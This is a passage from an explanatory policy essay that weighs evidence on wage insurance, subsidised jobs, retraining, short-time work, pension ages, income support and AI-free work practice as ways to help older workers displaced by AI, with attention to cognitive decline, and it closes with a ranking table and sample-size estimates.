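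Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000 more, or 26%, without counting the subsidy. They did not seem to end up in worse jobs, judging by their pay growth and the size and age of their employers. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

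Similar schemes in Canada and Germany achieved less, probably because few people used them. Canada required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and more than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job. A much larger scheme might lead employers to offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference.

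Nobody has tested whether wage insurance protects cognition. Eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work over four years, which is 0.315 years. At the yearly losses found after retirement, the average benefit would be:

0.315 × 0.06 = 0.02 SD

0.315 × 0.13 = 0.04 SD

The benefit of wage insurance is small partly because many of these people would have found work soon anyway. Its effect on employment also disappeared after four years. Wage insurance therefore seems to speed up people's return to work more than it prevents them from leaving work for good, which is probably the greater danger to cognition.

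The results may still apply to AI displacement, because the effect was similar across education levels and in areas with high and low unemployment. New York is considering its own scheme, which the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would set up.

### Subsidised jobs

People who have been out of work for a long time need more help than wage insurance provides. In 2017 Austria began offering long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over a fully subsidised job for up to two years, mostly in the public and non-profit sectors. A new government halted the programme after six months but let existing applicants finish. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2025) compares people on either side of the age limit. The sudden halt helped the comparison, because few people who had been too young had time to become eligible.

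Four years after the programme began, when all the subsidised jobs had ended, participants were 43 percentage points more likely to have a regular job. In the last two of those years they spent 256 more days in unsubsidised work. Ahammer and colleagues found little sign that participants had taken jobs from other people. The government recovered about 68% of the cost within four years. It could probably have spent less, since staying in the programme beyond about 16 months did not further increase employment.

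This effect is much larger than such programmes usually have. A 2018 review by Card, Kluve and Weber found that subsidised public jobs generally did little for later employment, while hiring subsidies for private employers had modest effects at first and larger ones later. The kind of work may matter. In Stockholm, a programme that created outdoor jobs such as picking litter left people unemployed afterwards, whereas jobs in more ordinary workplaces led to regular employment.

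The Austrian programme had no measurable effect on health care use in its first 17 months, and the researchers did not measure cognition. If participants would otherwise have spent those 256 days out of work, the same yearly rates would put the avoided cognitive loss at 0.04 to 0.09 SD. But Ahammer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cohen, Johnston and Lindner that found no decline in cognitive skills among unemployed Germans. If that is right, returning to work may prevent little cognitive loss.

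### Retraining

Retraining is popular with American legislators. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs introduced in the year to March 2026, and their two main aims are to collect better data and support training.

The best long-term evidence comes from the same trade scheme. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for retraining and longer unemployment benefits, and some investigators approved more cases than others. Because chance largely determined which investigator a group got, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022) could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Among 300,000 workers, those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over ten years, partly because more of them stayed in the labour force. Their advantage in annual earnings had disappeared by the end of the decade,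 but this matters less to someone displaced at 55, who may be ready to retire by then.

However, these are averages for workers of all ages, and Card and colleagues found that programmes of this kind help older people less. Older workers have fewer years to use a new skill, and many can't afford to go without pay while they learn it. A planned Senate bill would address the lost pay by taxing AI companies' revenue to fund retraining with a living stipend and health benefits, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026).

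Retraining may also suit workers whose jobs AI can do. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took government-funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers from highly exposed occupations, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 a quarter in 2022 to 2024. This evidence is weaker than if people had been randomly assigned to training, because those who choose it may be more determined. Many of the exposed trainees had been cashiers, office clerks or customer service staff, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), so the results may not apply to programmers.

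Most of the earnings gain came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI. Those jobs can pay better without being more mentally demanding, so higher earnings do not imply a cognitive benefit. The course itself might help cognition, since learning digital photography improved older people's memory in the Synapse trial, but nobody has tested this in displaced workers.

For older workers, the choice between retraining and wage insurance may not matter much in the long run. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that the two may have similar lasting effects on employment and earnings.

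### Short-time work

Under short-time work schemes, employers cut people's hours instead of their jobs, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Germany usually pays 60% of the lost net wage, or 67% to parents.

In 2012 Germany unexpectedly doubled the length of short-time work support from six to 12 months, but only for firms that had joined the scheme after a certain date. Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues found in *Short-Time Work Extensions* (2024) that a year after a firm joined, its workers were 2.8 percentage points more likely to still work there if it had the longer support. The margin of error was about six points either way, so the true effect could be zero. Workers just past the pension age, who could not receive the support, were as likely to keep their jobs as slightly younger colleagues who could. Firms seem to have used the scheme mainly for people they would have kept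 anyway.

Results elsewhere are better. *The Heterogeneous Impact of Short-Time Work* found that short-time work in France saved jobs more cheaply than wage subsidies would have, although some of the money went to firms that did not need it. *Evaluation of COVID-19 Short-time Work* estimates that about a third of the jobs supported in Austria during the pandemic would have survived without help. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that German firms can more easily avoid layoffs by holding down pay. Firms without the longer support did so, with wage growth up to 5.9 percentage points lower than at firms that had it.

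Short-time work is poorly suited to permanent displacement. It keeps people in their jobs until demand returns, and German firms can use it only if the reduction in hours is temporary. If AI has permanently taken over an adjuster's work, the scheme only postpones the layoff. That might give the adjuster time to retrain, but none of these evaluations tested that or measured cognition.

### Disability benefits

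People who receive disability benefits may hesitate to try working again if they would lose the money. A Norwegian reform let them keep some of it after returning to work, and Hyman, Kovak and Leive report that the additional tax revenue outweighed the cost. In the United States, Kouchekinia and colleagues name disability insurance reform and broader hiring subsidies as ways to keep people in work before retirement age. They would like more evidence of cognitive benefits among the people such policies target.

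Making it easier to return to work is different from making benefits harder to get. Under stricter rules, someone too ill to work would lose income without gaining any mental stimulation. They would also do little about claims from people who lack a job but are not severely disabled, since most of the additional applicants in areas with more robots already failed to qualify.

Neumark also called for flexible hours and phased retirement in an interview with Fortune (2026). Both could help people with health problems stay employed. But in a Japanese study, Mizuochi and Raymo found poorer cognition among people who stayed on part time with their old employer, so phased retirement may protect cognition only if the work remains demanding.

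### Higher pension ages

The pension age is the only policy here that researchers have repeatedly tested for its effect on cognition. Higher pension ages probably protect cognition a little on average, as the German reform suggests, though estimates vary widely and the benefit may be smaller for people in physically hard jobs. But they may harm health in other ways, since Bergschneider and colleagues found more diagnoses of depression and other conditions among women who retired later.

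A higher pension age cannot help people who have no job to keep, and it makes a displaced worker of 62 wait longer for a secure income, which may be dangerous. Coile, Levine and McKnight (2013) found that recessions late in Americans' careers eventually worsened their health, but not if the recession began when they were 62 and could claim Social Security. Younger workers faced long unemployment until they could claim a pension, and poorer health insurance until they qualified for Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65. Both are plausible explanations for the difference, but Coile and colleagues can't be sure of them.

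Reaching pension age also relieves some of the distress of unemployment. In a European study that Chan and colleagues cite, depression fell by 23% when unemployed people passed the age for early retirement, although their benefits and social activities hardly changed. Being retired is apparently easier than being unemployed, even on the same income. Raising the pension age would prolong that distress for people employers no longer want.

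A government that needs to raise the pension age could still let older displaced workers claim early. This would reduce the savings, and a few people might stop looking for work sooner. But Schmitz and Westphal found no cognitive loss among people who retired as early as they could, so an early pension may do little harm to those who choose it.

### Income support and health care

The case for income support is based on health. Sullivan and von Wachter found that displaced men who lost more pay had larger increases in mortality. Because illness can also reduce a man's pay, they predicted each man's loss from how well his old and new industries and employers paid. Men with larger predicted losses also had larger increases in mortality, which makes it more likely that money, or something closely tied to it, affects survival.

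Comparisons between places suggest that government support reduces the harm job loss does to health. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, according to a study cited by Chan and colleagues. Savings protected the Americans but made no clear difference in Europe, where governments provide more support. Within the United States, unemployment did less damage to self-reported health and raised suicide risk less in states with more generous benefits.

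Whether income support also protects cognition is unknown, because the cash payments in the Rohingya trial were too small and brief to settle the question. Benefits might prevent some dementia by reducing heavy drinking or long depression, but no study has shown this.

In October 2026 Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That would help in a deep recession. But if AI displaces workers in a few occupations while the rest of the economy grows, many could run out of benefits long before unemployment reached that level. A rule based on a worker's age or occupation would help these workers more.

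### Is cash enough?

Chan and colleagues, who work at the AI company Google DeepMind, argue that purely material policies such as a universal basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". In their review, they mainly recommend giving people as much choice as possible about leaving work, providing other ways to get what work offers besides pay, and building strong safety nets.

The case for giving displaced workers a choice rests mainly on studies of retirees. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they had to retire, and they report poorer mental and physical health than those who chose to, even after researchers account for income and earlier health. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance program gave workers over 50 a similar choice, between retraining and wage insurance.

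Chan and colleagues suggest volunteering, civic roles and government jobs to replace what work provides. They cite the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men in the 1930s. Participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. They also warn that people can become dependent on such jobs. Gulf states long provided well-paid public jobs, and many citizens struggled to adjust when oil prices fell and governments could no longer afford so many.

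Chan and colleagues' evidence that cash is not enough includes studies of lottery winners in the United States and Sweden, 85% to 89% of whom kept working. This shows that most people want more from work than money, but not that they would suffer without work. Chan and colleagues left out studies of basic income itself, which would have tested their claim more directly. Most of their evidence concerns wellbeing, and their section on cognition relies on three studies of retirement, including Rohwedder and Willis's, whose estimate was far too high.

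Supporters of cash payments can reply that poverty itself harms health and that people with enough money find their own activities, and the review contains good evidence for both points. Financial strain mattered most in the Australian study of unemployed people. More than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, and in one study about 70% went through retirement with little change in wellbeing, without anyone organising their days for them.

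The reply is convincing about health and happiness but less so about memory. In rural China, memory got worse even though the new pension gave people more money. But the substitutes Chan and colleagues prefer have not clearly protected memory either. They report benefits from as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week, but those figures come from comparing volunteers with non-volunteers, and healthy people are more likely to volunteer. Income support should therefore come first, with activities available to anyone who wants them. Making income support conditional on activities would take away the choice that the review presents as most important.

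### Practice without AI and trainee posts

Employers could require staff to do some work without AI, so that they can still check what it produces. This need not cost much. Suppose AI cuts the time an adjuster needs for a claim from two hours to one. If the adjuster handles one claim in 20 without it, the average becomes:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.05 hours

That is 5% more time than using AI for every claim. The employer should pick the claims at random, because staff might otherwise choose easy ones. It could then also track whether their unaided work is getting worse.

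No study described here tested such a rule, so nobody knows whether one claim in 20 is enough. The research on pilots suggests that practice should include diagnosing problems as well as carrying out routine steps. Such practice may be unnecessary in jobs like those of the experienced Norwegian doctors, whose skill barely changed after a period of working with AI.

Keeping trainee posts is more expensive. A beginner may produce less than AI would for several years and then leave for a competitor, so each employer has a reason to let others do the training. Governments could share the cost, as many already do for apprenticeships. The aim would be to have enough people who can supervise AI in 15 years. That is a reasonable precaution, but no evaluation shows how many posts would be needed.

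Neither measure does anything for people who have already lost their jobs, and there is no evidence that either slows cognitive aging.

### Ranking the options

The table ranks policies by how good the evidence is that they help older displaced workers in any way.

| Policy | Evidence on work, income or activity | Evidence on cognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wage insurance | Strong: more work for two years and higher earnings | None |
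| 2. Income support and health care | Fairly strong: less financial strain and probably better health | No clear effect in one small cash trial |
| 3. Subsidised jobs for the long-term unemployed | Very large effect in Austria, but weak results for most public job schemes | None |
| 4. Retraining | Strong for earnings, but weaker for older people | None |
| 5. Private hiring subsidies | Modest effect that grows with time | None |
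| 6. Letting people keep disability benefits when they return to work | Promising, from one Norwegian reform | None |
| 7. Short-time work | Mixed, and suited to temporary slumps | None |
| 8. Demanding courses and volunteering | More activity while the programme lasts | One encouraging small trial of courses, unclear results for volunteering |
| 9. Practice without AI and trainee posts | Untested, and aimed at people still in work | None |
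| 10. Higher pension ages | Keep employed people at work, but may harm those without jobs | The best of any policy, though only for people who keep working |

Four policies are worth adopting whether or not they protect cognition. Wage insurance should cost the government little or nothing, income support probably saves lives, and subsidised jobs and retraining can get people back to work. Subsidised jobs make most sense for people over 50 who have been unemployed for a year, since many others would find work without them. Practice without AI is also worth trying for safety.

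The case for other policies depends much more on a cognitive benefit. If the purpose is to protect displaced workers, paying for thousands of places on photography courses is hard to justify unless the courses improve memory. Raising the pension age further than public finances require, or preserving jobs that AI can do just to keep people mentally active, is also hard to justify unless the extra work protects cognition. The evidence for these benefits isn't strong enough to support any of the three policies.

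Kouchekinia and colleagues argue that the high cost of dementia could strengthen the case for programmes that keep people in work. Fortune cites an estimate that dementia cost the American economy $781 billion in 2025, so even a short delay in its onset would be valuable. But no employment programme has been shown to delay dementia, and a gain of a few hundredths of a standard deviation in test scores may not delay it.

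Governments could find out more by adding a short memory test to evaluations they already plan, though the studies would have to be large. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16 / d² people in each group to reliably detect a difference of d standard deviations. For the possible benefit of wage insurance, that means:

16 / 0.04² = 10,000 people in each group

16 / 0.02² = 40,000 people in each group

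A trial among people at high risk of never working again could be much smaller, because the benefit for each person should be larger. If a subsidised job prevented a loss of 0.2 SD, 400 people in each group would be enough.
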